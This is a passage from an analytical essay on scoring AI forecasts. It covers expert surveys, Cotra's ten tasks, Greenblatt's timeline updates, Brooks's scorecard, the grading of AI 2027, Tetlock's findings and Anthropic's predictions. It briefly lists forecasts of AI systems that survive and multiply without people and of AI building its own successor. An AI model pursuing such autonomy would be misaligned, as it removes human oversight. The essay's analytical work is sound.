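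Within a few months, AI far exceeded experts' expectations on a written virology test and fell short of them in the laboratory. People who read about only one of these results would conclude that biologists underestimate AI or that they overestimate it, depending on which one they read about. Epoch AI saw a similar split between benchmarks and real-world effects in the AI Digest survey, but the revenue result doesn't fit that split, because revenue is a real-world effect and forecasters badly underestimated it.

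### Medians, tails and volunteers

Most of the notable misses were underestimates. Median forecasts were too low for MATH, MMLU, Olympiad gold, Cybench, company revenue, hard programming problems and the virology test, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, altered images, public concern and the laboratory trial. How surprised the forecasters should have been also depends on the tails of their forecasts, which some studies recorded in much more detail than others.

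| Study | Reward | What each person stated | Highest surprisal for a very high result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Prizes for accuracy | A whole curve, with a limit on its width | No maximum |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Rewards for accuracy and persuasion | Percentiles up to the 95th | 4.3 bits |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | A place on a leaderboard | A median and an optional 80% range | 3.3 bits |
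| Longitudinal panel, from 2025 | A fee and prizes for accuracy | 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | 2.0 bits |

The last column depends on the highest percentile each person stated, as it did for Cotra's time-horizon forecast. The panel's forecasts stop at the 75th percentile, so they are good for tracking how typical expectations change but poor for identifying a result that experts had thought nearly impossible. In Steinhardt's contest, by contrast, the software produced very thin tails that some entrants didn't believe.

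The people who take part also differ from those who don't. The panel's organisers listed about 4,000 experts, and about 7% of them completed a survey. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups and found the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences nobody measured. For example, experts who think AI is overhyped may be less willing to spend 40 minutes a month forecasting it.

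A wrong forecast can be more informative because of who made it. Epoch AI points out that the AI Digest respondents expected powerful AI sooner than almost anyone. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half, and a more typical group would probably have been further off. Virologists who had agreed to forecast a trial about AI and biological risk overestimated what AI would do, but their error may have come partly from who volunteered.

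The best-informed people may also have to abstain. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, so he recused himself from the question. A commenter objected that prediction markets exist to draw out that kind of knowledge, and another replied that employees and testers have promised to keep it secret. As long as they keep that promise, some of the people who already know the next model's scores will not take part in public forecasts of them.

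## Individual forecasters who published what would surprise them

Tournament organisers need questions that hundreds of people can answer and that a published figure will settle. A forecaster working alone can instead ask about whatever her view of AI depends on, and say in advance what she would conclude from each answer. Ajeya Cotra did some of this in January 2026, when she listed ten tasks that AI might or might not be able to do by the end of the year, alongside numerical forecasts for time horizons, revenue and opinion polls.

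### Cotra's ten tasks

In each of five fields, Cotra named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by 31 December, and a harder one that she thought it probably still couldn't do. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she expected to be right about four of the five harder tasks, which gives each a 20% chance of AI doing it. The last column shows her verdicts of 13 August, from Planned Obsolescence (2026).

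| Field | Chance | Task | Cotra's verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | 80% | Play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done |
| Game play | 20% | Win at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | 80% | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear |
| Logistics | 20% | Organise an ordinary wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
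| Video | 80% | Make a 4-minute video with a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual errors | Close |
| Video | 20% | Make a film of over 10 minutes that she couldn't easily tell from a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | 80% | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest ones that people buy | Probably done |
| Game design | 20% | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that matches or beats a game she admires | Not done |
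| Mathematics | 80% | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done |
| Mathematics | 20% | Write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Met "in spirit" |

For the video and game-design tasks, the AI gets only a one-paragraph description. Cotra also added that, in unclear cases, the AI may spend about as much as a person would charge for the same task.

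The harder tasks help detect a year of much faster progress than she expected. If she had listed only the five easier tasks and AI progress doubled in speed, all five would be done, but she already gave that outcome a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power, if the tasks are independent). Even a rival who had been certain of it would gain a likelihood ratio of only 3 against her. If the harder tasks are also independent, her chance of all five being done is 1 in 3,125. The real figure is a good deal higher, because one better model could do several of them, but such a year would still be strong evidence against her forecast. The easier tasks help detect a slow year, since at least three of the five should remain undone only about 6% of the time.

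Each pair also works like the 20th and 80th percentiles she gave for the time horizon, so AI progress in every field can surprise her by being slower or faster than she expected. If an AI that can organise a wedding can also organise a birthday party, her numbers imply a 20% chance that AI does neither, a 60% chance that it does only the party, and a 20% chance that it does both. Doing only the party has a surprisal of 0.7 bits, and the other two outcomes have 2.3 bits each.

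### Scoring the tasks in August

The clearest success was in mathematics, where several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps spread over months. Anthropic's newer model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from what a ten-year-old would need.

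She wrote that the Pokémon prediction had been "falsified", which is confusing because she had given AI an 80% chance of completing the task, and it did. She uses the word for any task that AI completes. That suits the harder list, where she expected AI to fail, but it makes her correct predictions on the easier list sound like mistakes.

Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't show how she arrived at this range, but a simple count comes close to it. Her probabilities imply that AI should complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so at an even rate AI should have completed three. Her table lists three as done or probably done. Adding the mathematics paper makes four, which is 33% more than expected, and also counting the birthday party as half a task makes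 4.5, which is 50% more.

On a simple count, her conclusion depends on the two tasks whose status she found doubtful. Without them, AI was exactly on schedule. Three tasks by August would still have been fast, though, if she had expected most to be completed late in the year, as models improved.

The mathematics paper is the more important of the two. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Cotra at first thought this settled her prediction, but several people then told her that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that the prediction was wrong in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, but that AI writing was still so poor that the literal prediction might hold through the year. The surprisal is 2.3 bits by her reading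 and so far 0.3 bits by the literal wording.

Forecasters usually interpret an unclear result in their own favour, but Cotra counted this one against herself. That makes her more credible, but what she predicted is still unclear. She could have avoided this by saying in January whether an AI's proof would count if a person wrote it up.

She acknowledged that she had set the two video thresholds too close together. Making the first four coherent minutes may be the hardest part of making a ten-minute film, so one advance could achieve both. If so, she should have given the two tasks similar probabilities instead of 80% for one and 20% for the other. In August she said she wouldn't be very surprised if AI made the longer film by December.

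In January, Cotra had planned to rely on friends who understood AI well if a task was hard to test. She later delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They disagreed about the birthday party, which Fable thought had probably happened somewhere without anyone documenting it. Fable also thought at first that AI had managed the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that Fable was helping to judge a list that included a game it had played itself.

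The Slay the Spire task changed between the two posts. In January, the AI had to reach a win rate comparable to "a top player" after some time to learn the game as a person would. In August, Cotra restated the standard as a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", without noting the change. She may only have been clarifying what she had meant, but a top player's skill after 50 hours is a much lower bar than their eventual skill.

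The January and August wordings have given the same result so far. The best agents she found had won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels up, even with game-specific software that her rules exclude. But an AI could reach the 50-hour standard in December and still be far below the best players, which would make the prediction wrong under the August wording and right under the January one. She doesn't seem to have scored the list again since August, so all ten verdicts are provisional.

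### Why Cotra left her extreme forecasts alone

Cotra's January forecasts of extreme outcomes in 2026 included a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research, a 5% chance of an AI that outperforms the top expert in every field, and a 2.5% chance of AI systems that could survive and multiply without people. In August she said she didn't think the early arrival of the ordinary milestones meant she should mechanically raise these probabilities.

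Her reasons were that she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. This argument about the likelihood ratio is sound, because if AI would have done well on easily specified tasks whether or not it was close to automating research, its success on them is weak evidence that it is close.

Her other reason was that people she respects told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. If she now thinks they were right, she could have lowered her figure to correct for this, then raised it back to about 10% because of faster progress. But she never published the lower figure, so nobody can check the size of either adjustment.

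Leaving a probability unchanged as the deadline approaches can also amount to raising the estimated risk per month. If the 10% had been spread evenly over the year, only about 4% would have been left by mid-August, so keeping it at 10% would have meant more than doubling the monthly rate. If she thought nearly all the risk fell in the last months, she had little reason to lower it. The 5% forecast is easier to check because it depended mainly on AI research being automated "sometime in mid-2026". That hadn't happened by August, so the 5% should probably have fallen.

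She also replaced the January definition behind the 10%, under which firing the technical staff would slow progress by less than a quarter. The new definition was "parity", the point at which the leading company would be better off losing its technical staff than its AI agents. She disclosed the change and said she expected the two milestones to arrive at similar times.

### Updates written down before the year began

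Cotra worked out what her results meant after seeing them, but Ryan Greenblatt tried to do so in advance. Late in 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he described the progress he expected in 2026 and a much faster course that would fit Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. He then stated how he would update his views in four cases.

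| What happens in 2026 | How Greenblatt said he would update |
|---|---|
| About what he expects: by December, AI makes engineers at AI companies 1.75 times as fast and typically does tasks of nearly a day | Slightly later dates and less chance of fully automated AI research before 2029, but more confidence that current methods will reach powerful AI within 15 years |
| The fast course, up to June: AI makes engineers about 3 times as fast and usually completes tasks of several weeks | For fully automated AI research, 20% before May 2027 and a median of about mid-2029. For powerful AI, 15% by early 2027, 25% by the middle of 2028 and a median at the start of 2031 |
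| Clearly slower than he expects | Later dates, and more chance that powerful AI is a long way off |
| Faster than he expects, but slower than the fast course | Earlier dates, and a belief that progress is speeding up sooner than he had thought |

Only the second row has numbers. If the first half of 2026 had followed the fast course exactly, Greenblatt would still have put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at only 15%. Readers who thought that too low could object before the evidence arrived.

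In the first row, he expected the most likely kind of year to push his dates later. As he notes in a footnote, this is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because a much faster year would have made them a lot earlier. His numbers allow a rough check. He thought that the fast course would probably lead to engineers working more than ten times as fast by December, an outcome to which he gave only about 15% overall. The fast course can therefore have had at most about a 30% chance. If it had 10%, then

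6% = 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × x

and x is 5%. A year without the fast course should lower his forecast by one percentage point, while a first half that followed it would add nine.

AI soon progressed faster that year than Greenblatt had expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which he wrote after changing his mind in February and March, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. This matches the direction in the fourth row of the table, but he gave no number there, so we can't tell whether he moved as far as he had planned.

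The size of the move depends slightly on the milestone. His 30% is for parity in AI research, and he gives perhaps 26% for full automation, meaning that firing all the people would slow progress by only about 5%. Going from 15% to 26% doubles the odds. (The small gap between his two figures also supports Cotra's view that her two definitions would be met at similar times.)

### A gap of four that turned out to be twenty

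Greenblatt attributed the change to underestimating AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that require no new ideas and are easy and inexpensive to check. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now estimated that it was about twenty times as long, and thought that more than a hundred was plausible. The difference between four and twenty is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

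He thinks he overlooked that easy checking helps both when a model is trained and when it works. A company can train a model on easily checked tasks because it can grade the attempts automatically. The model can then use the same kind of check while it works. It writes tests, sees which ones fail, fixes the program and repeats this for as long as the budget lasts. A bad decision does little harm because the tests reveal it. The model often doesn't notice its mistakes on tasks that call for judgment.

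Part of his evidence came from his own experiments. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and an hour or two's worth of written guidance. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, although the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task where others had already found most of the improvements, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding good ideas.

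The direction of his error is fairly convincing, since others had reported similar feats, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The factor of twenty is much less certain. He put the true horizon on such tasks anywhere from a month to several years, and he didn't disclose what his software projects were, so an outsider can't reproduce the number from what he published.

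Greenblatt also listed observations that pointed the other way. AI judgment was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, and agents did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects. Their time horizon was also far shorter when they had to succeed nine times in ten. These observations help explain why he doubled his odds instead of multiplying them by five or ten. Most AI research is hard to check or depends on judgment, so the ability to do very long software tasks that are easy to check removes only some of the obstacles to automating it.

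In the same post, he made a new forecast that the 50% horizon on these tasks would be "years to decades" by the end of 2026, if the tasks were reasonably difficult. The forecast will be hard to score because no organisation regularly publishes that figure, and few people will pay engineers for years to establish how long such a task takes.

### Down in August, up in February

Greenblatt had made another large change to his forecast about six months earlier, in the other direction. At the start of 2025 he had thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps reaching an 8-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by August. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, METR measured its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%,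 and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Many people update on a breakthrough, but fewer update when a breakthrough they had thought possible fails to appear. Greenblatt did lower his probability when fast progress didn't appear, though he hadn't said how likely he thought it was. The size of that drop implies how much he should have raised his probability if fast progress had appeared, given how likely he thought it was. If he had given it one chance in four, seeing it should have raised his probability from 25% to 55%. He could have published that number in January 2025, and readers would have learned much more from it than from the word "plausible".

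Greenblatt used the whole year's results in his 2025 post, though a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. He put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, and thought a single jump in April might explain the difference. By early 2026 he had revised his 2025 figure to about 3.5 months. Later models account for some of the change, and METR's new set of tasks, which made the trend steeper, may account for some too.

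Within a year or so, then, he went from 25% to 15% and back to about 26%. This could look like overreaction, and there is a way to test for it. If p is a forecaster's probability today and p′ her probability after the next piece of news, conservation of expected evidence means that p′ averages out at p. It follows that

average of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′)

If a forecaster gives an event probability p, then p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty, which is largest at 50%. Over a long record, the squares of the changes in her probability should add up to about as much as her uncertainty has fallen. A forecaster who swings back and forth without becoming surer is reacting to noise.

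Greenblatt's two moves add up to 0.022, while his uncertainty rose from 0.188 to 0.192. The mismatch is small, and two moves are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone with a dated list of his probabilities can repeat the test in 2029.

### Brooks's earliest and latest years

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) graded his predictions for the eighth time. He made them on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In his January tables, he keeps the original wording and dates and adds new comments beside them.

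Brooks gives years instead of probabilities. "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" that it will have happened by then, and "NIML" that it won't happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050. The format is easy to read, but a NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated year, so it still counts as accurate if the event happens thirty years after that or never.

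He predicted that people would use cargo landed on Mars no earlier than 2032 and have a permanent colony there no earlier than 2036. He now thinks these dates were wildly optimistic, but expects to mark both predictions as "not wrong" when the years arrive. A reader who only counted his correct predictions would not learn that he had been too hopeful.

A prediction with both an earliest and a latest year can be wrong because the event comes too early or too late, as with Cotra's pairs. Only two of the 14 rows in Brooks's table on robotics and AI have both. In one, he predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it by 2018. Brooks counts large language models as the next big thing. The central paper behind them appeared in 2017, and he dates their general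 acceptance to 2023.

He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. The public already knew about ChatGPT in December 2022, and he decided that it became the big thing only during the following year. A stricter judge could have marked the prediction as a month too late. The prediction was also broad enough to fit almost any successful technology, so it is better evidence of his sense of how fast ideas spread than of his understanding of what AI would become able to do.

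Brooks had expected companies to be selling a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, and he marked this as too optimistic. He was also too optimistic in hoping for a laboratory demonstration by now of robots that carry parcels from a van to the door. Overall, he judged that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Outside AI, he was surprised by how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew, at 38% a year for eight years.

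In mid-2026, Brooks scored seven more predictions before their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). One was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, had been in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027. Brooks also relaxed his definition to allow taxis that get advice from remote staff. This made his prediction harder to get right, because the event became easier to achieve, and that is the safer direction for a forecaster who changes the rules.

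However, forecasters who close questions early because they feel sure of the answers can't be surprised by the outcomes later. He marked six of the seven as correct because he was sure the events wouldn't happen in time. The seventh, regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, was too optimistic, although he introduces it as one of two predictions that events had proved correct.

Early in 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for technologies that seem to have arrived but don't work as promised. Waymo's cars, for example, can send requests for help to people. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that they blocked junctions. Brooks has a point, because his prediction was about cars that drive themselves. But the category can only help predictions that something would take a long time. An enthusiast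 could add the opposite category, for technologies that work but that critics refuse to recognise.

His 2018 list has 19 predictions left, five of them labelled "not in my lifetime". He has also made five new predictions for the decade to 2036, which are harder to score. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, although he adds that it may improve markedly.

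In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another sceptic, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. That is about what a forecaster who was 95% sure of each prediction should expect. How much this record supports his view of AI depends on what his opponents would have predicted. His first prediction for 2026 is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubts that many people would publicly disagree. If few do, being right will give a likelihood ratio close to 1, which would barely favour his view over theirs.

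### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI companies fully automate coding and then build superintelligence during 2027. The story describes one possible course of events, so it contains no percentiles. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, scores it by comparing how far each quantity had moved by the end of 2025 with how far it moved in the story over the same period. Overall, progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the story.

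This measure can reveal a forecasting error that comparing scores would miss. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The project counts the best score as 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain, and calls progress surprisingly slow. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), called a score of 82% at the end of September "remarkably close". The project and the review probably allow different amounts of computing per problem, but the review also considered only the distance from 85%. A forecast of no progress would have been 2.5 points away from 74.5%.

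A pace figure depends on its starting point, and the forecasters revised one of theirs. The scenario estimated how much AI was speeding up research on AI software in early 2025. METR's trial with experienced programmers later convinced them that this estimate was too high. They came to think the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only about as large as they had first estimated for the start of the year. Measured from the old estimate, it had hardly changed, even though they believed it had risen a good deal during the year.

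One of the authors commented on AI Futures Project that this grade was "arguably" unfairly harsh. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts likewise explains that the very low speed-up figure, 17%, mostly reflects a change of mind about the speed-up's level, not its rate. So the 65% partly measures how wrong the authors were about AI at the time of writing, not only how fast it moved afterwards.

They also had to decide which curve counted as their prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which they had drawn incorrectly. They reported both numbers, since critics can fairly hold them to the published curve, but testing whether the model works requires the model's actual output.

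The method of combining the grades also matters. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors consider less central than what AI can do, so they averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They chose the less flattering method, but they did so after seeing the results, and the choice greatly affects their forecasts. If progress runs at s times the scenario's pace, an event m months into the scenario should come m/s months after publication. In the scenario, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, about 21 months in.

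| Method | Pace | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average of categories | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The project also adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff. With that adjustment, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace moves the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.

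By the summer of 2026 the authors estimated the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and used 75% for their extrapolations. Progress may well have sped up, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the authors had also dropped some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in so low. They could have separated the effect of faster progress from the effect of the changed list by applying the old list to the new data.

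A pace figure can show that the scenario's literal schedule was too fast and which parts of the story are furthest behind. It can't measure how surprised the authors should be, because they never gave a probability for a pace of 65%. When they published, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Assuming a steady rate, that implies a pace below 50%, so progress at 65% was slower than the scenario predicted but faster than he had expected.

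The scenario still makes checkable claims about 2026. In it, AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of the year, and the leading company earns $55 billion in annualised revenue. Lifland and colleagues derived a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's November report, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, the research speedup, which had one of the worst grades in February, had almost caught up with the scenario by the autumn.

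## How predictions are reinterpreted after the event

Rodney Brooks and AI 2027 graded their own predictions against wording that anyone could look up. Many forecasters never do this. When events contradict their predictions, they say that they meant something else or that the failure doesn't count. Some of these explanations are correct, but forecasters who are fooling themselves give the same ones.

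### The defences Tetlock recorded

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years and published the results in a 2005 book. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book by Collins, describes the method. For each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts averaged 12 years' experience but did barely better than someone who gives every outcome one chance in three. Simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past did better than the experts.

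The experts' accuracy depended on their style of thinking, not on their experience or whether they were forecasting in their own field. Those who combined many smaller ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast better than those who applied one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs.

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their failures, and sorted the explanations into seven kinds. The last column of the table lists what might make each kind fair.

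| Defence | What the expert claims | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The forecast depended on something that never happened | She named the condition beforehand |
| Outside shock | An unrelated event interfered | She would excuse a rival for the same reason |
| Almost happened | A small change would have made her right | She also counts her narrow successes as near failures |
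| Only the timing was off | It will still happen | She gives a new date |
| Nobody could have known | Politics is too chaotic to predict | Her probabilities were close to even |
| The right mistake | It was safer to err in this direction | She said beforehand which error she preferred |
| Bad luck | Unlikely things sometimes happen | They happen to her about as often as she says |

The experts used these defences selectively. Many said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none excused a rival's failed prediction for that reason. Near misses also can't explain a long run of failures. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of each of twenty independent forecasts and eight of them fail. She may be able to call all eight near misses, but if each forecast really had a 90% chance of coming true, eight or more would fail in only about one in 2,400 such sets.

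Tetlock tested some of the defences. He adjusted the scores to allow for forecasters who had preferred one kind of error, and the hedgehogs still did worse. Some hedgehogs said the questions covered too short a period for the major trends to show. But they believed in very different trends, so at most a few of them could have been right.

In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock described how liberals and conservatives both found ways to explain the Soviet collapse without giving up their views. Liberals had been sure that Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement whose other members help them find excuses. A well-known AI forecaster with thousands of online followers has the same kind of help.

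Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far their own earlier probabilities implied they should. Foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her theory, and a result occurs that was four times as likely under a rival theory. Her odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50% confidence. The average fox would stop at 62% and the average hedgehog at 74%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after results that should have made them less confident.

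Experts who use vague words, as Zvi Mowshowitz did with "surprising to me but not shocking", may not need to defend their predictions afterwards. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context.

### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known prediction about AI at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

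The forecast's dates are clear. AI should have been writing 90% of the code by some point between June and September 2025, and might have been writing nearly all of it by March 2026. But the second half of the forecast can't fail, because the word "may" allows for any outcome. The forecaster also didn't define "the code", and whether the forecast came true depends heavily on the definition.

Suppose a company's engineers add 100,000 lines of code a month to its products, and AI writes 60% of them. The engineers also use 300,000 lines of throwaway scripts a month, all written by AI. AI then writes 60% of the code the company keeps, but 90% of all the code. The percentage also depends on who counts as the author of a line that an AI suggested and a programmer corrected, and on whether the count covers one company or the whole world.

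| Whose code, and which lines | Evidence |
|---|---|
| All code that anyone writes | Nobody counts it |
| Code that Anthropic keeps | Probably more than half AI-written in late 2025, by Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, and over 80% in May 2026, by Anthropic's |
| Single-use scripts at Anthropic | A larger share than of the code it keeps, by Greenblatt's estimate |

Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in late 2025 that, as he understood it, the prediction hadn't come true, though the situation was somewhat complicated. Anthropic's own later figure supports him. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, eight months after Amodei's deadline. "Over 80%" doesn't rule out 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so if it had reached 90%.

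Amodei defended the forecast in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that it had come true at some places, including Anthropic, and that the share of lines was a weak measure. The first point narrows the prediction to the companies where it was most likely to come true. He had made the forecast to a general audience without naming a company, so "the code" sounded like code in general. A listener who ran an ordinary software business and planned her hiring around the forecast would have been badly misled.

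He also told Patel that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a broad look back at three years of AI progress. But it would make the code forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, since two extra years would extend a deadline of September 2025 to September 2027.

Saying that only the timing was off can also hide a large error. Suppose AI started writing 90% of code in September 2026. That would be only a year late, but it would have taken 18 months, three times Amodei's upper limit of six. If his forecast for early 2027, about two years away when he made it, were off by the same factor, the predicted advance would come about four years late.

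He was right about the direction, however. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code before February 2025. Anyone who expected in March 2025 that the share would stay below half for several years was less accurate than he was, at least about Anthropic.

Greenblatt also thinks the share of lines is a poor measure, because it has no clear connection to how much useful work gets done. In autumn 2025, when AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic kept, its staff estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster. Critics and supporters of the forecast therefore agree that even a clear success would have shown less than a reader might infer from the number.

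### From "we expect" to "could"

Anthropic has made a much larger prediction about what it calls powerful AI. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do at a computer and to work alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt collected Anthropic's statements about when powerful AI would arrive.

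| Statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | It "could come as early as 2026", or might take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House science office, March 2025 | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| The same submission | It "will be built during this Administration" |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |

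The blog post attributes its forecast to Amodei's essay, but the essay's forecast was much weaker. The submission also allows for the whole of 2027, while the post's forecast ends early that year. Anthropic was using a strong and a weak version of the forecast in the same month, so the forecast changed without having failed first.

Greenblatt thought "we expect" implied a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean about 25%. He read the sentence about the current administration, which ends in January 2029, as implying a probability of perhaps 80% for that date. For early 2027, he settled on a reading of about 50%, compared with his own estimate of 6%.

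The choice of reading matters because a supporter can make it after the outcome is known. If powerful AI arrives on time, the supporter can cite "we expect", read it as 50%, and credit the company with a gain of 3.1 bits on Greenblatt. If it doesn't, the supporter can cite "could", read it as 25%, and count a loss of only 0.3 bits. Holding the company to 50% would make that loss 0.9 bits. Proper scoring rules don't let a forecaster choose between two probabilities after the outcome.

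To make the claim testable, Greenblatt worked out what powerful AI would have to be able to do. It should be able to automate AI research almost fully and, in most scientific fields, take over nearly all the research that people at any one company can do remotely. It should also be able to do the vast majority of remote office jobs, though there might not be enough computing power to replace everyone at once. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027.

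Greenblatt's test is generous. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but allowed for the first half. He doesn't require Anthropic to release the system, and the forecast would not clearly fail if a model could automate AI research but not office work. People could therefore argue about a wide range of results, though he considers the automation of AI research the minimum. He also invited Anthropic to correct his interpretation, and a correction now could still make the forecast stricter or looser before the outcome is known.

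Anthropic's more recent statements use other milestones. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If powerful AI could do that, as Greenblatt's first requirement suggests, then Clark should put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at no more than about 30%. In September 2025 he had confirmed that he still held something like the company's original view. He may have changed his mind since, or he may always have meant only that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027.

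The forecast hasn't failed yet, however, and some of the later evidence favours it. In Greenblatt's timeline for powerful AI in March 2027, research engineers would be working five times as fast by September 2026, and AI would have almost fully automated their work by December. He also guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Eli Lifland and his colleagues later derived the same speed-up from METR's study of Anthropic in October 2026. By Greenblatt's conversion, Anthropic's engineers would have been working about ten times as fast, which would put the company on or ahead of his timeline. But his conversion was only a guess, and AI may have been speeding up research in ways other than engineering, so it is too early to call the forecast either wrong or nearly right.

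### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt found it unclear how much the 2028 date was a prediction and how much it was just an ambitious goal.

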